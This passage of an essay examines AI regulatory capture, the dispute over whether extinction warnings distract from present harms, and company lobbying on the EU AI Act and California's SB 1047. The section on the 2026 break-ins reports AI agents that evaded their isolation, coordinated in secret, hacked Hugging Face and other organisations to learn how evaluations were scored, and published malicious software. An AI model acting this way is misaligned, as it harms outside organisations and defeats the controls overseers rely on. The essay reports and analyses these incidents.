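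Their absence does not prove that anyone shut them out. To show exclusion, a critic would need to know whom the organisers invited to the workshop, who declined, and whose comments they ignored. Researchers may also write a paper with whomever they like. The absence becomes a problem if officials treat the paper as the starting point for a law, because those who arrive later have to argue against an existing text.

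Defenders of industry involvement reply, with good reason, that only the developers know how their models work and what the tests reveal. In 2023 few people outside OpenAI could have said how GPT-4 behaved before its safety training, and a standard written without that knowledge might have been useless. But a government can get this information by questioning companies or requiring reports, without asking their staff to help design the rules.

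Newer research casts some doubt on how much evidence companies bring when they take part. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments about AI that businesses, universities, civil society groups and others had sent to American federal agencies. It used language models to extract and help classify each comment's sources. In comments of equal length, civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

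Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters, 5 per cent of the total, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

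These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public. They are much weaker evidence about private meetings, testimony or joint papers like the one in July 2023. The sample included businesses of all kinds, not only AI developers, and a company's most valuable knowledge may be in unpublished test results, which it cannot cite. Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the comments changed a rule. Still, an agency can evidently get a good deal of published AI research from universities and campaigners, and needs the developers mainly for what they haven't published.

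## Did warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Experiments on more than ten thousand people suggest that reading about extinction does not make people much less worried about the harms AI already causes. Few people have measured whether the warnings changed what journalists covered, what foundations funded or what officials discussed, so those effects are harder to judge. The critics have a stronger case when they say that companies use safety work to prevent binding laws. But companies had used the language of fairness for the same purpose years before the extinction warnings of 2023.

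### The critics' case

The argument began with the first big public warning of 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute.

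The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google, replied on 31 March with her co-authors on an earlier paper about the dangers of language models. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), they complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that people today should give great moral weight to the far future, and called it a dangerous ideology.

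They also objected that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" makes software look like the responsible party, when people built it and companies profit from it. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence use the language of safety to evade accountability.

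Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of the earlier paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science".

On 30 May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed it. In June, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al. 2025) identifies two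 complaints in the editorial. The first is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which attracts investment to AI companies and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

Before the British summit in November, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of technology companies. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), they wrote that the "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised". Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists their other complaints: the dominance of big technology firms, the closed nature of the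 event and its narrow focus on speculative risks. Amnesty International (2023) asked governments not to build their commitments on "alarmist narratives".

These critics made several claims, and each needs its own evidence because any of them could be true while the rest were false. The simplest is that people who hear warnings of extinction become less worried about discrimination or fraud. Some critics meant that the warnings draw news coverage away from present harms, and others that they draw away money and staff. The most serious accusation is that companies talk about distant dangers to avoid responsibility for present ones.

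### Did the public worry less?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the simplest claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Nobody took part twice. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

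They divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate problems such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

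Participants in the first study then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

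| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look significant by luck.

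If extinction headlines distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the adjustment, this difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). It is still the best evidence for distraction in the experiments and worth taking seriously. But Study 3 was larger and found a slight change in the other direction. Its P-values imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points was unlikely there, for either likelihood or impact. A simple average of the two impact results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points, which is too small to support the critics' fear.

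In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two about equally on impact, even though one meant the end of humanity, so perhaps they didn't take that scenario entirely literally.

The experiments provide limited evidence about distraction. Participants answered straight after reading, and five headlines add little for people who had already seen a year of such stories. More importantly, ratings don't show how people divide their attention. Someone can give high ratings to both bias and extinction, and being asked about bias reminds them of it. The same person might read only about rogue machines for the rest of the week. The researchers did ask some participants to rank the risks or support a petition, but they based their published conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

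In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The result is limited evidence about how editors, foundations or ministers allocate their limited pages, grants and meetings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

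*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides a different kind of evidence, about which warnings would get people to act. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risks, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they are unlikely to have set out to belittle the risk of extinction.

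In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions comparing messages from a set of 18, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, they ranked fourth.

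This method always puts some theme last, so coming last doesn't mean that nobody cared about it. The survey also didn't test whether one worry displaces another. Wording may have mattered too, since one strange message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Still, a message that people find so uncompelling is unlikely to draw their attention away from other harms. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the May statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

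### News coverage, money and researchers

The claim that warnings of extinction drew news coverage away from present harms is supported by many anecdotes but few counts of stories. Gebru and her co-authors were dismayed by the favourable coverage of the pause letter. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist reporting on AI often has existential themes. But showing distraction would require evidence that stories about bias or surveillance became rarer than they would otherwise have been. That is difficult to establish because ChatGPT's arrival increased coverage of almost everything to do with AI.

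In a 2023 review that Swoboda and colleagues rely on heavily, Grunewald used search interest as a rough measure of attention. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to people worried about existential risk than to their critics. He used Google data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations, after accounting for general interest in AI.

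Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero for ten of the 14 topics. The estimated effect was positive for Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the reply to the pause letter, and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. It was slightly negative for "AI ethics" and negative by 0.3 standard deviations for copyright, although raw interest in copyright went up over the same period. Grunewald admits that his causal model is not accurate, since other events surely affected several of these topics together. Even so, the copyright result illustrates how an average effect near zero can conceal a loss for one issue.

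He also looked at Twitter followers and grants. Several prominent critics gained followers faster after the warnings than before. The Ford Foundation, a large American philanthropy, gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised the annual amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, but did not say by when.

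The main critics did not lose their funding in 2023. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so the August grants may have been under discussion before the warnings began. The figures also stop in 2023, and growth doesn't rule out displacement, because the grants might have grown faster without the warnings. In May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave GovAI a single grant of $3 million, more than the two August grants combined. A small organisation working on biased hiring software could reasonably feel outspent even as its own income rose.

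In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords on several kinds of harm. Papers on AI safety, which they define broadly, rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. False information remained a leading subject throughout, as did discrimination and hate speech, both well ahead of malicious uses such as weapons and cyberattacks. In company documents, discrimination was a main concern from the beginning, while weapons and cyberattacks gained attention over the last two years of the period.

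Chalkidis and Søgaard didn't count papers on loss of control, so they can't show whether that subject grew at the expense of others. They did find a gap that neither side of the dispute had talked about much. Only ten of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with risks to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. They offer several explanations, including what the law requires, what is easy to measure and the industry's hold over academic research. They don't mention talk of extinction as a cause, though they say their list is based largely on their own perception.

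The best evidence of a shift inside government comes from the Bletchley summit. Of its four roundtables on risks, three covered matters related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The two-day meeting had a fixed number of sessions, so time spent on one subject left less for others. The British government said that existing international processes and national policy were the best places to deal with bias and misinformation.

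Swoboda and colleagues defend that choice by comparing the summit to a climate conference, which nobody expects to deal with habitat loss. This is a partly fair defense of the summit's topic, but companies sell the same biased software in many countries, so present harms are not simply local. The comparison also doesn't answer the letter's complaint about who was invited, since a summit on catastrophic risk could still have included trade unions. The staffing of Congress is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether the senators with Horizon fellows would otherwise have had an expert on discrimination or no AI expert at all.

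### Safety work as a defence against law

Evidence that executives signed a statement is not enough to support the accusation against companies. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) offer a mechanism. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on AI safety, so the critique comes partly from inside the field. They use a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing networks. In this framework, a company can reduce the burden of a law by avoiding it, as the networks did when they designed software to get around copyright, or by changing it, usually through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use safety techniques to change the law.

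The critics' best case is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy of the form "if our tests show this capability, then we will add these protections". Such a policy is reassuring only if the tests are trustworthy, and the companies describe them in scientific terms. But when governments consider binding rules, the same companies stress that the science is immature. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023 while urging the American government to help develop it. In Anthropic's 2024 response to California's SB 1047, Amodei wrote that this immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

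The two positions support each other. Describing the tests as rigorous makes voluntary promises seem sufficient for now, while describing them as immature makes more research seem the sensible next step. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help to pay for that research through a joint fund. As the science becomes more respectable, the voluntary system looks more respectable too, and the tests are never considered good enough to become law.

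Yew and Judge make a related point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Companies increasingly use one model to supervise another and advertise how little human labour this needs. That draws attention away from the workers who label data and filter disturbing material, and makes it harder to say which person is liable when a model causes harm. Gebru raised a similar concern about blame in 2023.

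They claim only that the techniques can have this second use, not that the techniques fail or that the companies' stated reasons are false. This makes their argument hard to refute, but also weaker than it may first appear. To show that evaluations delayed a law, they would need to identify a bill that legislators dropped or softened because of the evaluations. AI Now Institute sees such influence in the agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and says the government had been persuaded to regulate AI "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". The agreements show that the government and the companies were close, but not that Washington would otherwise have passed something stricter.

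The science of evaluation might really be immature, even if companies benefit from saying so. Carpenter and Ezell, who were not selling a model, also found that nobody had established good indicators of catastrophic risk. The way to tell whether a company is using the immature science as an excuse is to ask what it would accept in the meantime. Outside testers, mandatory disclosure and liability do not depend on a mature science of evaluation, so a company that also resisted those could not easily blame the state of the research.

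Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, have other answers to the accusation against companies. They think extinction talk would be a risky tactic because it makes voters and politicians more anxious and so more inclined to regulate. Tobacco and energy companies, by contrast, usually played down the dangers of their products. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the American financial regulator that the company's contracts discouraged them from reporting safety concerns, a restriction that would be strange if the company wanted to frighten the public.

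The first of those answers doesn't address Yew and Judge's argument. On their account, the company doesn't need a calm public because it needs worried officials to turn to the people who run the tests, and fear may help with that. The tobacco comparison also works less well for a product whose makers can present its dangers as a sign of its power. The complaint about contracts is stronger, though it concerns only one company.

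Yew and Judge's own evidence supports a better objection, which is that companies also resist regulation without invoking extinction, sometimes by appealing to concern about present harms. Google asked the European Union in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, on the grounds that it was critical to innovation. Yew and Judge also cite Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that technology companies had responded to the scandals of 2018 by promoting voluntary principles and technical fixes for "bias" and "fairness", partly to steer governments away from strict rules on things like police use of facial recognition. Half of Yew and Judge's paper is about companies that use encryption or artificially generated data, in the name of privacy and fairness, to escape laws about personal data.

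It seems that a company can use whichever harm is in the news to distract from others. Meta did this with present harms when Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that people should worry about current problems, such as how to detect AI-generated content, instead of "speculative future risks". Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by a writer from the safety camp, doubts that Meta cared much about present harms and suggests that it benefited from the quarrel between the ethics and safety camps. On this view, the quarrel itself is the distraction, and it leaves the companies free to oppose both camps. The suspicion about Meta's motives is no better documented than the suspicion about OpenAI's, but it is at least as plausible.

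### Do the two concerns compete?

Most people who made the distraction charge assumed that attention is limited. Blake Richards, an AI researcher, and three co-authors made the argument explicit in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a dramatic subject can draw everyone's attention at once. That is a reasonable explanation of how distraction could happen, but it doesn't establish which subjects would lose attention. Time spent on AI extinction might otherwise have gone to AI discrimination, or to something unrelated to AI, such as tax policy.

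Those who disagree think that interest in one danger of a technology spreads to its other dangers. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023), Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers who work on AI safety, argued that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. Huw Price, a philosopher who used to help run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to Nature in *Big bang, low bar* and asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Some people whose views Swoboda and colleagues discuss expect present harms to worsen steadily into a disaster, without any superintelligent machine.

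The two groups wanted some of the same things in 2023. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but complained that fearmongering overshadowed them. If a rule lets outside researchers examine a model, they can find out whether it discriminates against job applicants as well as whether it helps with weapons. Protecting whistleblowers can also help expose both kinds of harm.

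Arvind Narayanan was a critic of the 2023 proposals and had argued against licensing with Kapoor that June, so he had no obvious reason to concede the distraction argument. But when Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong about the argument and had thought so for over a year. He added that their experiments tested individual opinions, and that rival coalitions in policy were a separate worry. He didn't think that worry had come true either, because the two camps had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

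But some remedies do compete. A licence for models above 10^26 FLOP would not cover a small program that screens job applications, so passing that law alone would not help the applicants the program rejects. The camps also disagree about open models. Mozilla signed the letter about the summit and published its own statement in favour of open models the next day, while the July white paper called for developers to withhold the weights of the most dangerous ones. Swoboda and colleagues concede that people with different views of the risk can favour different technical work. Cleaning bias and abuse out of the training data, for example, may help with discrimination but do nothing about a model that pursues goals of its own.

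The dispute also leaves out people in poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an essay on global AI governance, argues that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes what AI may do to these countries. It cites the disinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before language models existed. In its view, the fear of extinction reflects whose livelihoods richer countries have in mind.

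Much of this dispute comes from a disagreement about how likely catastrophe is. In *Nature and the machines*, Price and the historian Matthew Connelly accuse the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. Even a modest chance of extinction would justify moving some attention away from lesser harms, and "distraction" would be the wrong word for it. If the chance were practically nil, any attention to it would be wasted, even if it took none away from other harms. For this reason, Grunewald came to think that the two sides should argue about the risks themselves. That's sensible advice, but arguing about the risks wouldn't explain to someone why their roundtable was cancelled or never scheduled.

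### The break-ins of 2026

In 2023 the harms were fairly easy to sort into present and future, because discrimination already had victims and court cases, while machines that escaped human control were in thought experiments and films. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 doesn't fit either group very well. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

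Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of that month, Anadolu Agency reported. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

These were present harms by any ordinary standard. The intrusions happened on known dates, the victims were other organisations, and identifiable companies were running the tests. Gebru's point that responsibility belongs to the builders applies fully. One could describe the intrusions as corporate carelessness without mentioning superintelligence, and anyone who wants OpenAI to pay for the damage has good reason to.

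Yet the break-ins were also small examples of what the July white paper had warned about, that models would do things their developers neither wanted nor predicted and get past the controls meant to contain them. The agents broke in to find a marking scheme and weren't trying to harm humanity. What they did was very far from causing extinction, so it is weak evidence on whether the May 2023 statement was right. But in 2023 a critic could call loss of control imaginary because nothing like it had ever happened outside a laboratory, and that objection would be hard to make now.

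Lawmakers may therefore find it useful to distinguish harms that have happened from harms that nobody has yet seen. Loss of control now includes both. A duty to report incidents, or to pay for the damage they cause, would cover the Hugging Face attack whether lawmakers see it as negligence or as a warning. Rules designed for an AI takeover would still rest mostly on forecasts.

Official attention had begun to shift before the July attack, though not because of open letters. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing centre, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, dismissal had turned into something like mild panic, and the same centre was to review new models.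 The immediate worry was a model good enough at finding software flaws that the National Security Agency was using it on Microsoft's products. The administration had dismissed three years of warnings about extinction, but it took notice when it could see what a model did to ordinary software.

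## What did the companies lobby for once real bills existed?

When lawmakers drafted binding rules, most of the leading AI companies tried to soften or stop them. OpenAI, Google and Meta did so in Brussels and Sacramento. Their lobbying fits corrosive capture better than the entry-barrier capture that critics feared in 2023. Anthropic and Elon Musk broke with the others over California's bill. The dispute since 2025 over whether national rules should replace state laws is harder to judge, because a company that asks for a national rule may also be trying to escape a stricter state law.

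### OpenAI's request in Brussels

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, covering transparency, traceability and human oversight. In 2022 European lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should count as high-risk by default. OpenAI sent three employees to meet Commission officials that June, and in September it sent a seven-page paper that stayed private until TIME published it with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

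OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and permission to make safety updates without waiting for a new assessment. Allowing those updates could have made the systems safer and saved the company money.

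The negotiating position that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment and exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now thought this exemption was very much what OpenAI wanted. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied in the same direction, so nobody can say how much of the result was due to OpenAI.

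OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The timing also weakens the charge of hypocrisy. The company wrote its paper two months before ChatGPT appeared and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He told senators that licences were not meant for the models that existed then. A company could consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and strict ones for far more powerful models.

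Altman's remarks in London in May 2023, the same month as his Senate testimony, are harder to explain. He told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, then soon said it had no plans to leave. By then the act was close to becoming law, while the American licence was only an idea. OpenAI did accept some duties, and a spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported a separate category for foundation models, with a shorter list of requirements. OpenAI tried to dilute the rules, which fits the prediction for corrosive capture.

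Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, instead of on the developers of general-purpose models. Because the companies using AI are often smaller than the developers, this kind of lobbying can weaken a rule for the largest companies while making it harder for small ones to comply, even when nobody has asked for a licence or another barrier to entry.

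### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

The Parliament's text still placed obligations on foundation models, and the companies next tried to remove them in the final talks with the member states. On 9 November 2023, a meeting about these models broke down when Germany, France and Italy turned against regulating them at all. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies and mentions the fears of two start-ups, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

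Later that month the three governments' joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, where it falls short and how the developer has tested it. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. Sanctions might follow, after a further study, only if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting themselves.

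The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", with stricter duties for the most powerful models. This is odd if they only wanted to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, because the upper tier would have applied mainly to American companies. They may have expected their own companies to reach that tier soon, or they may have accepted Aleph Alpha's argument, which the group LobbyControl found in the company's lobbying papers, that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models.

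Both start-ups had unusual access to officials for their size. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Mistral had 22 employees and was little more than two months old when its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital policy department. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French AI company, attended a dinner with President Macron and wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and the state had announced it the next.

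Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he had said "we need more regulation" of AI, even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. The next year he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies called the act a threat to competitiveness. The release of ChatGPT in the meantime may have changed his mind, but the fact that his view changed after he switched employers is better evidence of bias than anything critics found about the July white paper's authors. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues.

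Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed changes to the AI Act, according to an article that Corporate Europe Observatory published during the negotiations. The group calculated that 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 had been with corporate interests, though its later figure for the year was 78 per cent. By either figure, companies had far more access than anyone else, but the figures don't measure what they achieved with it.

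Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the big technology firms had captured the process. The companies gained a lot from the final deal of December 2023, which dropped most of the duties the Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models, including checks on fundamental rights, and kept mainly transparency rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us". Anyone who thinks the Parliament's version was the right law has good reason to see this as corrosive capture.

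But the three governments did not get what they asked for either. The act imposes binding duties on developers, with heavier ones for models above 10^25 FLOP, which is the two-tier approach the governments had rejected. Compared with their joint paper, the act is a defeat for the lobbyists. Mensch's remark doesn't settle whether the lobbying worked, because a company can also manage well under a good law.

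In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was investing €15 million. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed that the American companies lobbied less towards the end, once Mistral was making the case for them. Microsoft may have planned this, or it may have seen no need to lobby when a popular French start-up was already winning the argument.

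Newcomers and established companies were on the same side, which the theory of entry-barrier capture does not predict. Mistral resisted rules it might struggle to meet, as a newcomer would under the theory. The theory also predicts that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would want those rules, but they did not. Wei and colleagues also report that an interviewee in Europe described companies trying to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have asked for a lower threshold.

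The lobbying continued after the act passed. In early 2025 Meta called a draft of the voluntary code that explains how developers can comply "regulatory overreach", in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026), by the same group and LobbyControl, traced proposals to loosen the EU's digital laws to requests from large technology companies. A match between a request and a proposal shows that the proposal pleased the company, but officials worried about Europe's economy might have proposed the same thing anyway.

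### What California's bill required

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first American bill on frontier models to reach a governor's desk. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Developers would also have had to protect the weights from theft, hire outside auditors, report safety incidents, and be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. The bill did not require permission to train or release a model, so it was much milder than the licensing Altman had asked for.

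The state attorney general would have enforced the bill. In the version before the Assembly in July 2024, the maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a training run that cost $139 million, the estimated price of 10^26 operations in 2023, the maximums would be about $14 million and $42 million.

The $100 million threshold would have kept smaller developers exempt as computing got cheaper, which a fixed compute threshold alone would not have done. But it would also have exempted a model as dangerous as those the bill covered once somebody could train one for less than $100 million.

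### Who opposed it, and why

In June 2024, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill required compliance with "standards that don’t exist" and placed unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta published its models' weights, so these obligations would have affected its business more than OpenAI's. Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, ThePrint reported.

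Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's investment firm, made the fullest case that the bill would entrench large companies. In a letter of 2 August, it argued that big software companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle certifications and audits, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. The firm said it had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, so it knew the start-ups' position and had a financial interest in their success.

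Some of the firm's evidence was poor. It argued that start-ups would cross the $100 million line because many had raised more than that from investors. But the line applied to the cost of training one model, and start-ups also have to spend the money they raise on salaries and experiments. The firm also claimed that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold was for fine-tuning, the further training of a model that was already covered, but the firm compared it with the total used to train models such as GPT-4 from scratch.

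Its complaint about modified models was stronger. It read the July text as applying to anyone who altered a covered model in any way, however little they spent, which could have included a start-up building on open weights. Anthropic asked to change the same part of the bill so that a modified model would count as new only if the further training cost at least $10 million or a tenth of the original cost, whichever was greater.

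Andreessen Horowitz made two claims that are hard to reconcile. It wrote that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech", and also that nearly every major developer had objected to it. If Google, Meta and OpenAI stood to gain, they may have opposed the bill because they misjudged their own interests, or because they thought the burden of the rules outweighed any harm to their rivals. In either case, they were not trying to use this bill to shut out competitors.

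OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August. In a letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons and national security were matters for federal agencies, which had the expertise, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and might drive companies out of California. He thought states should deal with narrower problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes. Critics had accused OpenAI in 2023 of talking about catastrophe to avoid rules on present harms, but in this letter it asked the state to focus on present harms and leave catastrophic risks to federal agencies.

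Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to giving enforcement powers to state agencies. His preference for federal rules is reasonable, since a dangerous model can cause harm beyond one state. But the federal measures he listed were much weaker than what Altman had requested, because none would have created a licence. They included support for a government testing institute, a programme to give researchers computing power, and President Biden's executive order, whose commitments Kwon said "reinforced our existing practices".

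OpenAI asked for a strict rule when none was near a vote, then opposed a milder one that was about to pass. This is the clearest difference between its public requests and its lobbying. It could have appeared more consistent by campaigning for a specific, binding federal bill with comparable duties.

Musk, who owned xAI, took the opposite view. On 26 August he posted on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. He had warned about AI for years, and he was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, which the bill would have covered. But the bill would have covered xAI too. Within six months the company released Grok-3, which exceeded both thresholds by the available estimates.

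### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's position is the most informative because the company went through the bill in detail. In July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made all the company's proposed changes. In August, after the committee had amended the bill, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the result was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but said it wasn't certain, which fell short of the support it had offered in July.

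| Anthropic's request in July | Result, by Anthropic's account in August | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Done, but another agency got some of its powers | Lighter |
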